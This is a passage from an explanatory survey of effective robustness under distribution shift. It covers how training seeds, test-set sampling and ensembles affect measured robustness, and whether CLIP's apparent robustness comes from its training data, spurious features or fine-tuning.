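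The estimator is unbiased over random test sets, but a single estimate can be far off or even negative. The relative standard error of a variance from R runs is about √(2/(R − 1)), which is 47% for ten runs. In the 64-pass case, real differences account for only about 5% of the measured variance, so ten runs could not detect them. Ten runs are more informative on Camelyon17, where the standard deviation is 6.4 points on a test set of at least 10,000 images. Independent errors on that many images can't give a standard deviation above 0.5 points, so the variation must come mostly from real differences.

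Such differences can also occur without a distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

Controlling only some of the randomness doesn't reduce the variation between runs much. In fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, changing only the initial weights produced about as much variation as changing every source of randomness. Even multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 led to a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with entirely different seeds.

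### Why seed differences look like robustness

To study distribution shift, Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated their distribution-wise variance on five test sets. One of these, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. The last two columns of the table show 95% ranges, calculated from the standard deviations σ, for the difference between two single runs (±1.96 · σ · √2) and between two averages of five runs (±1.96 · σ · √(2/5)).

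| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) | Difference between two single runs, 95% range | Difference between two five-run averages, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 | ±0.09 | ±0.04 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 | ±0.20 | ±0.09 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | ±0.50 | ±0.22 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | ±0.50 | ±0.22 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | ±0.71 | ±0.32 |

The difference between the first two rows and the last three is more reliable than the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. On ImageNet, the measured standard deviation was 0.118 points, and most of the measured variance came from chance in the finite test set. With 1,000 runs, the error in the measured variance is about half as large as the part that reflects real differences between runs, so the true value for ImageNet or ImageNetV2 could be close to zero. Sampling error of this size can't explain the value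 for ImageNet-Sketch.

On a plot of true ImageNet-Sketch accuracy against true ImageNet accuracy, the 1,000 networks would form a nearly vertical column, because OOD accuracy varies more than seven times as much as ID accuracy. A typical run differs from the average by 0.034 points of ID accuracy. On a trend with a slope near 1, that corresponds to only about 0.034 points of OOD accuracy. Nearly all of the variation in OOD accuracy therefore appears as variation in ρ, as it would if the networks came from 1,000 training methods with equal ID accuracy and different robustness.

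The measured points form a wider cloud because chance variation on the ImageNet test set also shifts them horizontally. This variation is unrelated to the chance variation on the sketches, so the points don't line up along the trend. ID accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation between runs on each of the other test sets. That figure understates the link between true accuracies, especially for ImageNetV2, where the measured differences between runs are mostly chance on both test sets.

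Unlike on CIFAR-10, a training run that scores well by chance on ImageNet-Sketch is also better at classifying new sketches. But its advantage hardly extends to other shifts. Accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R had the strongest correlation, probably because both datasets contain sketches, and their R² was only 0.14. The R² between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was 0.001.

A theory that Jordan credits to Cohen-Wang and colleagues may explain why the differences are larger on shifted data. They analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Plain gradient descent changes its weights only in directions that occur in the training data, so the weights in other directions keep their random initial values. These leftover weights have no effect on ID examples but affect shifted examples that differ in those directions. This resembles the Gaussian model in "Accuracy on the Line",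 where a classifier's distance from the line depends on how its weights happen to align with the shift. Jordan takes the ImageNet-Sketch result as confirmation that the theory also holds for neural networks. The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out other causes, and Jordan still calls the cause unknown in the main text of the paper.

### An error bar for ρ

The value ρ = y − β(x) depends on the OOD accuracy y, the ID accuracy x and the fitted trend β. If a new seed changes x by δx and y by δy, ρ changes by about δy − m·δx, where m is the slope of the trend on plain axes at the model's ID accuracy. For a line with slope w on logit axes,

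m = w · β(1 − β) / (x(1 − x))

In the first section's worked example, m is 0.938 × 0.214 / 0.16 = 1.25 at 80% ID accuracy. For an average of k runs, the variance of ρ is then

Var(ρ) = (σ_y² + m²·σ_x² − 2m·σ_xy) / k + σ_fit²

Here σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of ID and OOD accuracy across runs, σ_xy is their covariance, and σ_fit is the standard error of the trend at x. The 95% error bar is ±1.96 times the square root of the total. The formula assumes the model was not used to fit the trend.

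The covariance matters because runs that differ only along the trend have the same ρ. In that case σ_y = m·σ_x and σ_xy = m·σ_x², so the expression in brackets is zero. If the runs form a vertical column, σ_x and σ_xy are close to zero, so the expression is close to σ_y².

The standard error of the trend can come from refitting it on random samples of the baseline models, as Taori and colleagues did, or from the usual regression formula. With N baseline models, z for logit(x), z̄ for the average of their values zᵢ, and s for the standard deviation of the residuals on the logit scale,

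σ_fit ≈ β(1 − β) · s · √(1/N + (z − z̄)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

The trend is most certain near the average ID accuracy of the baseline models and least certain at the ends of their range, so it is hard to judge how far an unusually accurate new model is from the trend.

For ImageNet-Sketch, if m is 1 and the covariance is negligible, the variance from seeds is 0.257² + 0.034² = 0.067. This gives ρ a standard deviation of 0.26 points, almost the same as that of OOD accuracy alone. If the standard error of the trend were 0.2 points (an invented value), the error bar would be ±0.64 points for one run, ±0.45 for an average of five and ±0.41 for an average of twenty. Getting it below ±0.39 would require more or better baseline models, not just more runs.

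When two methods have nearly equal ID accuracy, the error in the trend affects both values of ρ equally and cancels in the comparison. The ±0.71 and ±0.32 points in the table are therefore good approximations of the uncertainty from seeds in a difference in ρ on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Luck in the choice of test images

The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. Most of this uncertainty is common to all models and shifts the trend along with their accuracies, so it affects ρ much less than it affects raw accuracy.

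Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks show how much sampling error training runs share when they are tested on the same images. At an accuracy of 94.4% on 10,000 images, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 0.23 points. Independent errors alone would give 0.145 points. The remaining variance, about 60% of the total, comes from drawing easier or harder images for the test set, which affects every run equally. The usual interval around a single model's accuracy therefore overstates the chance variation in one run's score on a fixed test set, and it also leaves out real differences between runs.

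A paired comparison removes the shared part by comparing two models image by image. Suppose model A classifies 71% of 10,000 images correctly and model B 70%. If they had been tested on separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±1.26 points. On the same sample, only the images that exactly one of them gets right matter. If b is the share that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is

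√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b = 6% and c = 5%, the interval shrinks to ±0.65 points. These values are plausible because Mania and Sra's models often succeeded on the same images. For ρ, one would repeat the calculation on the ID test set and multiply the difference found there by m.

This interval applies to two particular networks. Comparing two training methods from one run of each also requires adding the distribution-wise variances of the runs. Adding their test-set variances instead would count the coin-flip noise twice. On ImageNetV2, including the runs widens the interval only from ±0.65 to ±0.68 points. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 images, so the images alone would contribute ±0.29 points if b and c were the same as on ImageNetV2, but including the runs widens this to ±0.77. The better way to narrow the interval would therefore be to add test images on ImageNetV2 and training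 runs on ImageNet-Sketch.

The balance also varies outside computer vision. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studies fine-tuned language models but not specifically distribution shift, found that training variance was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

### How many runs a claim needs

On ImageNetV2, random seeds alone probably don't explain the ρ values of 1 to 2 points that Taori and colleagues found for some networks trained on extra data. Jordan doesn't report the standard deviation measured on ImageNetV2, but scaling the coin-flip noise from ImageNet's 50,000 images to ImageNetV2's 10,000 gives about 0.26 points. With the slope of 1.11 from Recht and colleagues, ρ for a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.29 points and a 95% range of ±0.58. Even if none of the 86 networks with a robustness intervention were truly more robust,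 the highest ρ among them would be about 0.7 points from this noise alone.

This estimate assumes that other networks vary as much as a ResNet-18. It also leaves out lasting differences between ordinary designs, such as GoogLeNet's ρ of 1.01. Repeating GoogLeNet's training would show whether its ρ was due to chance, but judging whether a gain of 1 point from another method is unusual requires knowing how far ordinary designs typically lie from the trend. Differences of a tenth of a point between single runs, such as the one between the network trained on brightness changes and its baseline, are too small to interpret.

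The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. Suppose the true gain is g points and the standard deviation σ is known and equal for both methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / g² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / g²

| Test | σ (points) | Runs per method for a gain of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
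| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-18 | 0.257 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.4 | about 640 | about 160 | 26 |
| HANS, pairs on which the same-words shortcut fails | 12 | about 2,300 | about 570 | 91 |

Confirming a gain of half a point on ImageNet-Sketch takes five runs. On Camelyon17, the leaderboard's ten runs are too few to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points. Testing whether one method's average ρ is above zero takes half as many runs as comparing two methods, if the trend is estimated precisely.

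Researchers must usually estimate σ from the same few runs, which widens the intervals. The ±0.32 points for two five-run averages on ImageNet-Sketch become ±0.37. The intervals widen much more with three runs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image-recognition system on a fixed split of ImageNet-R with three seeds each. One version was 0.10 points better on average, with a paired 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. If the standard deviation had been known in advance, the interval would have been less than half as wide.

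Averages can also hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned CLIP models to decide whether an image shows two identical objects. With one combination of network and training images, most of the five runs reached nearly 100% OOD accuracy, but one did much worse. With another combination, two of the five did much worse. The main results are medians, which don't show how often runs fail. An average would not describe either group of runs accurately. Plotting each run as its own point avoids both problems.

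Seeds can affect other kinds of robustness even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted how many of 100 test images came with a mathematical proof that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. The 11 papers they surveyed had reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals.

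The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao stopped each training run when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The networks also don't match the methods and datasets behind the published gains. Still, networks that did well on half of the 100 images also did well on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96, so the differences between networks were not just due to the choice of test images.

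Averaging over several shifted test sets can reduce the influence of seeds, much as averaging over runs does. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to judge how reliable its answers are. When the task changed, the standard deviation of one method's score between seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 on the average of three. If the variation were independent across datasets, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.10 / √3 = 0.058. However, an average over several shifts can hide a method's gain on only one of them.

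All these requirements concern claims about a training method. Testing whether one particular downloaded network is robust requires enough test images but no further training runs, because the network's seed is already fixed.

### Ensembles move along the trend

Researchers can also combine repeated runs into a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities that the separately trained networks give to each class. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members on both ID and OOD data, and some researchers have attributed this to the variety of the members' predictions. If variety made ensembles more robust, they would lie above the trend for single networks.

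Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They trained each design five times and built ensembles from four of the five runs. They took the single-network trend from 137 CIFAR-10 networks by Miller and colleagues and 78 standard ImageNet networks by Taori and colleagues. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

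The ensembles moved up along the trend but did not rise above it. Lines fitted separately to ensembles and single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. For a model with 30% ID error, a 1% difference in slope changes the predicted OOD error by about 0.3 points, so a small robustness gain remains possible. Ensembles of different designs with similar ID accuracy didn't rise above the trend either, and neither did three methods that use less compute by imitating an ensemble within one network.

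Abe and colleagues also examined why greater disagreement on shifted data doesn't make ensembles more robust. They used the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. On this score, an ensemble's advantage over its average member is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. That variance is higher on OOD data, but mostly because individual networks are uncertain about more of the images. When they compared images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ID and OOD data.

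On CIFAR-10, one wider network had almost the same Brier score as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ID images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

These tests did not include Camelyon17 or HANS, where runs of the same method can learn different solutions. On HANS, an ensemble would combine networks that rely on a shortcut with networks that mostly don't, and its accuracy would depend on how many of each it contains and how confident their predictions are.

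## CLIP: whether models above the trend are robust or trained on different data

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP models were much further above the ImageNet trend than almost any model in the testbed of Taori and colleagues. They had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images rather than from ImageNet's labels. CLIP might therefore be more robust than ordinary classifiers, or ImageNet might be the wrong test set for measuring its in-distribution accuracy.

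### Classifying images by comparing them with sentences

CLIP, which stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. At every training step, CLIP receives 32,768 images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

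−ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) )

where T is a number that CLIP also learns. Each caption has a matching loss, with the roles of images and captions exchanged, and training minimises the average of both. To collect the 400 million pairs, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, searched the web for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

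A trained CLIP model can classify images zero-shot. You write one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. A small difference in similarity can produce a confident prediction. If "dog" scores 0.30 and "cat" scores 0.25, and T is 0.01 (the smallest value allowed in training), the odds of dog over cat are e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

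The wording of the text used for each class also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, putting "A photo of a" before the class name adds 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences per class adds another 3.5. The best CLIP model reaches 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

### How much of the gap closes

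The table compares this model with NoisyStudent, one of the strongest networks in the 2020 testbed:

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | NoisyStudent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 80.2 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 95.3 | 88.0 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 95.2 | 67.7 |

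CLIP is 12 points less accurate on ImageNet but more accurate on five of the seven shifts. You can't calculate its accuracy gaps directly from the table because several test sets, such as ImageNet-R, contain only some of ImageNet's classes.

Radford and colleagues matched the classes and averaged over all seven shifts. They report that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, but the reduction varies between test sets. On Recht and colleagues' fitted line for ImageNetV2, an ordinary model with 76.2% ID accuracy would score about 64.4%, a gap of 11.8 points. CLIP's gap is 6.1 points, about half as large. Its ρ of roughly 5.7 points is still well above the 2.1 points of the best model in the 2020 testbed.

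Part of CLIP's gain on the video frames comes from being able to use any class names. To recognise a person in a YTBB-Robust frame, an ImageNet classifier has to use its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can compare the frame with the word "person". Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average ρ by 5 points, with most of the increase coming from a few datasets.

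Copied test images don't seem to explain the results. Radford and colleagues searched their training data for near-copies of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and by 0.6 points at most. ObjectNet's images can't be in the training data, because they are newer. The search may have missed some copies, since nobody could check 400 million images by hand.

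"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, explains its robustness by arguing that a model never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. The paper adds that such a model can still exploit patterns that its web data share with the test sets, and that the variety of the data or the use of language might be the real cause. Most of CLIP's advantage disappears once a classifier on top of it is trained on ImageNet's labels, which fits several of these explanations.

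### Captions, prompts, loss or data

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the captions, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and this text, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the same images and their class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

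The text had a large effect on accuracy. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet with real captions and 50.5% with a template that contained only the class name, slightly more than the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. None of these choices lifted the models above the trend. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on all 400 million captions, also raised accuracy but not ρ.

For the reverse test, they kept the 15 million captioned photographs of YFCC, on which CLIP does gain ρ, but removed most of the language from training. They first trained an image encoder with SimCLR, which teaches it to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. They then fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

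| Trained on YFCC | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images and captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then a classifier on 11% of the images | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models have similar ρ, and both are above the ImageNet trend. The second model still relies on language, because its labels come from captions, but simple word matching was enough.

Fang and colleagues found no robustness gain from the other factors they tested. They tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts, including ones padded with random words. Some combinations raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as replacing some answers with random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods that don't use text had little or no ρ. For training set size, they relied on earlier experiments in which models trained on random subsets of the data stayed on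 the trend.

They concluded that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness almost entirely, and they attributed this robustness to the distribution's diversity. Their experiments support the conclusion better than the explanation, because replacing ImageNet with YFCC changes the subjects, styles and class frequencies all at once, and they didn't vary diversity separately. The CLIP models trained on real captions also had ImageNet accuracies below 40%, so the experiments can't rule out that captions improve robustness only in much more accurate models.

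A survey of more than 200 models seems to support the view that learning from language makes models more robust. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) counts a classifier as robust if it has at least 75% ImageNet accuracy and keeps at least 90% of its accuracy under natural shifts. Only three models met both criteria: ALIGN (which kept 98%), BASIC (97%) and CLIP (94%). All three learned from images and text. The best model trained without captions, NoisyStudent, kept 81%.

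That share normally rises with ID accuracy, which should have favoured NoisyStudent, the most accurate of the four on ImageNet. The main problem is that the three models differ from the rest in several ways at once. All three are large networks trained on at least 400 million images, and they could classify ImageNet zero-shot, while most of their competitors had learned from its labels. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of captions from that of data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question, with the loss, the dataset and the captions as candidates.

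### Changing the ID test set reverses the ranking

Fang and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis even for models trained on YFCC. Shi and colleagues built a second in-distribution test set from YFCC by matching captions with ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample of the images. Plotting accuracy on the YFCC test set on the horizontal axis instead reversed which group of models looked more robust.

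An invented example shows how this can happen without any difference in robustness. Suppose one model has learned from ImageNet and another from YFCC, and each scores 70% on images from its own source and 60% on images from the other. Suppose also that OOD accuracy depends equally on both skills:

logit(OOD) = 0.5 · logit(ImageNet) + 0.5 · logit(YFCC) − 0.4

Both models then score 55.6% on the shifted data. If other models from each source show the same logit difference between the two ID tests, the results are:

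| | Model trained on ImageNet | Model trained on YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| YFCC accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| OOD accuracy | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| ρ with ImageNet as the ID test and ImageNet models as the baseline | 0 | +11.0 points |
| ρ with YFCC as the ID test and YFCC models as the baseline | +11.0 points | 0 |
| ρ with both ID tests | 0 | 0 |

Each model appears to gain 11 points when tested against the other's baseline. The prediction from both ID test sets removes the false gain, and it extends to k training sources with accuracies x₁ to xₖ:

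β(x₁, …, xₖ) = expit(w₁ · logit(x₁) + … + wₖ · logit(xₖ) + b)

In practice, Shi and colleagues compared two sources at a time, because each additional source requires training more models to fit the baseline.

The change was largest for LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Shi and colleagues trained 37 models on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models on 15 million LAION images, and 56 on mixtures. They then downloaded other CLIP models that had taken no part in the fit, including some from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. The table shows ρ in points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

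| Models | ImageNet as the only ID test | ImageNet and LAION as ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on mixtures | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION, downloaded | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The single-test baseline here is fitted to all three groups of trained models together, so the ImageNet models fall below zero. The difference between the ImageNet and LAION models shrinks from 11 points to almost nothing, and in the same comparison with YFCC it shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7.

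Adding a second predictor always improves a least-squares fit a little, but the improvement here is too large to dismiss on those grounds. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. The OpenCLIP models are a stricter test because the baseline was not fitted to them. They also use vision transformers, while the CLIP models in the fit used ResNets.

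The OpenCLIP models' average ρ of 1.30 understates some remaining errors. They still have a ρ of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, but small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet partly cancel it in the average. SLIP, which combines CLIP with SimCLR, still has an average ρ of 3.2 points on YFCC. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP, because the altered images it learns from may be a different training distribution.

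The method can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP models because their training data are private, so the result for OpenCLIP is the closest available substitute. The method also assumes that images from ImageNet and LAION resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test images. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch if LAION contains many sketches.

### Removing the training images that look like the test

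In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION contains many images like those in ImageNet-Sketch. They measured similarity by comparing the images' embeddings in a CLIP model. About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-copy in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Of ImageNet's own test images, 0.14% had a near-copy in LAION and 2.67% had one in ImageNet's training set.

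A CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when even the closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images raised accuracy, because common objects drawn in a plain style may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

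To test the cause directly, they retrained CLIP without the LAION images that most resembled the test sketches. They started from 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set, with the class names as captions. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's own photographs were.

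| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million LAION images | 62.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 72.6 | 44.8 |
| With ImageNet added | 68.7 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-Sketch (8.3 million removed) | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-R (5.7 million removed) | 68.7 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
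| Without images similar to any of six test sets (12.4 million removed) | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing the images similar to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% ID accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained model still has a ρ of about 31 points, down from about 36 before the removal. The most similar images therefore account for roughly 15% of the advantage.

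The first two rows also show the problem that Shi and colleagues identified. Adding about 1.1 million ImageNet images to the training data raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 1.6 on the sketches, and slightly lowered it on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the line from Recht and colleagues gives a ρ of 5.4 points before the addition and 3.7 after it. By this rough calculation, adding the images removes about a third of the advantage.

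Sketches remain a familiar style after the removal. For a test sketch of a dog, the removal takes similar dog sketches out of the training data but may leave sketches of cats. CLIP could combine what it learned about sketches in general with what it learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they didn't measure true OOD performance, because they had no reliable way to remove an entire style. They would have had to decide, for example, whether a photograph of a tattoo counts as a sketch.

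The deletion may have left some close matches in place because the similarity measure can miss them. Radford and colleagues had tried CLIP's embeddings in an early search for duplicates and found that the embeddings responded mostly to an image's meaning. They sometimes missed near-copies with fine textures, such as fur or stripes.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet test sets, CLIP performed about as well as with 200 million, so the images that resembled none of the test sets added almost nothing to performance on these tests. CLIP thus doesn't need near-copies of the test images, but it does benefit from training images that are broadly similar to them.

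### A property of the model or of its data

Fang and Shi disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a model's position on the plot depends mainly on its training data. Fang and colleagues call a model's height above the ImageNet trend robustness and attribute it to the data. Shi and colleagues hold that the baseline should already account for the data, which leaves almost no robustness to explain.

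The more useful definition depends on the decision you are making. If you are choosing between a downloaded CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier to recognise both photographs and sketches, CLIP's higher accuracy on sketches is a real advantage, whatever its cause. If you are designing a training method and the data are fixed, only a gain with the same training data matters, and neither study found such a gain from CLIP's use of captions.

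A baseline with two ID test sets can also hide the benefit of good data. A test set drawn from LAION may contain some of the drawings that make LAION useful for ImageNet-R. A model that has learned to recognise drawings then scores higher on that ID test set, which raises its predicted OOD accuracy and lowers its ρ. This is correct for comparing methods, but the lower ρ does not mean that the model gained nothing from the drawings.

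Data that none of the training sources cover would be a better test of the model's own robustness. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after finding almost no similar images in its training data. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88.4% of the digits correctly, while a simple linear classifier on raw pixels reached 92.5%. The linear classifier had the advantage of training on MNIST, but the task is easy enough that CLIP's result is still poor. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and that the approach instead relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

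### Tests aimed at CLIP's weaknesses

Web data can also teach a model misleading associations, such as between an animal and its usual surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on pictures of birds with swapped backgrounds. CLIP classified 88.3% of water birds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

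In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested models on CounterAnimals, a benchmark of photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. They reported that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models in the uncommon surroundings, which reverses the ranking on most ImageNet variants. However, the benchmark was designed to be hard for CLIP, so the comparison is biased against it, much as ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50 that misclassified its images.

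Later audits disagree about how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds a gap of more than 5 points between the two groups of photographs for every CLIP model it tests. For two of the models, separating the animals from their backgrounds hardly changes the gaps, which are about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar species. It tests 18 versions of CLIP on COVAR, a new benchmark that varies these factors systematically.

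Results on other misleading cues are more favourable to CLIP. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly they showed such cues and used the two ends of the ranking as the ID and OOD test sets. Among 89 models, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest ρ, and CLIP's ρ fell significantly when a classifier on top of it was trained on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) also found CLIP better than linear classifiers at resisting misleading visual cues, but much worse when a class name was ambiguous or an image contained text. The word "crane" may refer to a bird or a machine, but an ordinary classifier can't confuse the two meanings because it doesn't use the class names. Larger CLIP models did better, and more detailed prompts helped.

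*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 image-text models, including SigLIP2, a newer family than CLIP with a different contrastive loss and different training data. The tests used photographs with misleading labels stuck to the objects, generated animal pictures whose descriptions an algorithm had chosen to cause mistakes, and ImageNet-A. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the classification tests. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A, where they scored 34.2%, and on the photographs with misleading labels, where they scored 31.6%.

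The audit reports raw accuracy without a baseline trend, but the adversarially fine-tuned models had ImageNet accuracy comparable to standard CLIP's, so lower ID accuracy is unlikely to explain their losses. SigLIP2's lead is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may be more varied or better targeted, but checking this with the method of Shi and colleagues would require a test set drawn from those data.

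## Fine-tuning: robustness gains that shrink as accuracy rises

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than a good ordinary classifier, so people who need high accuracy on one task usually fine-tune it on that task's data. Fine-tuning raises its ID accuracy but removes most of its ρ. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tested pretrained models after every pass through the fine-tuning data to see when ρ falls.

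### The path of one model across the plot

Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are ResNets of several sizes pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT. They gave each network a new output layer and usually trained only that layer. They also fine-tuned six common networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, and trained the same architectures from scratch for comparison.

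A pretrained network starts fine-tuning near the trend, at low accuracy. As both accuracies rise, it moves above the trend until ρ peaks, and then ρ shrinks while both accuracies keep rising. Networks trained from random weights stay close to the trend throughout. On ImageNetV2, the pretrained networks' peaks match the ρ of zero-shot CLIP, which is 5.9 points when measured against the paper's trend. For the largest network pretrained on JFT, ρ falls to about 1 point by the end of fine-tuning.

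The pattern hardly depends on the learning rate, the loss function or whether the whole network is trained, but it does depend on the test set. When Andreassen and colleagues tested the same JFT network on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, ρ also peaked and declined, but it was still positive at the end of fine-tuning. They did not know why these two test sets differed from ImageNetV2.

### What raises the peak

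They took networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The peak robustness gain on CIFAR-10.1 rose with the number of pretraining images and levelled off at the largest sizes. The highest peak came from 32 million images, about a tenth of JFT. All the networks were pretrained for the same number of steps, so the larger sets may have needed longer training to show their full benefit.

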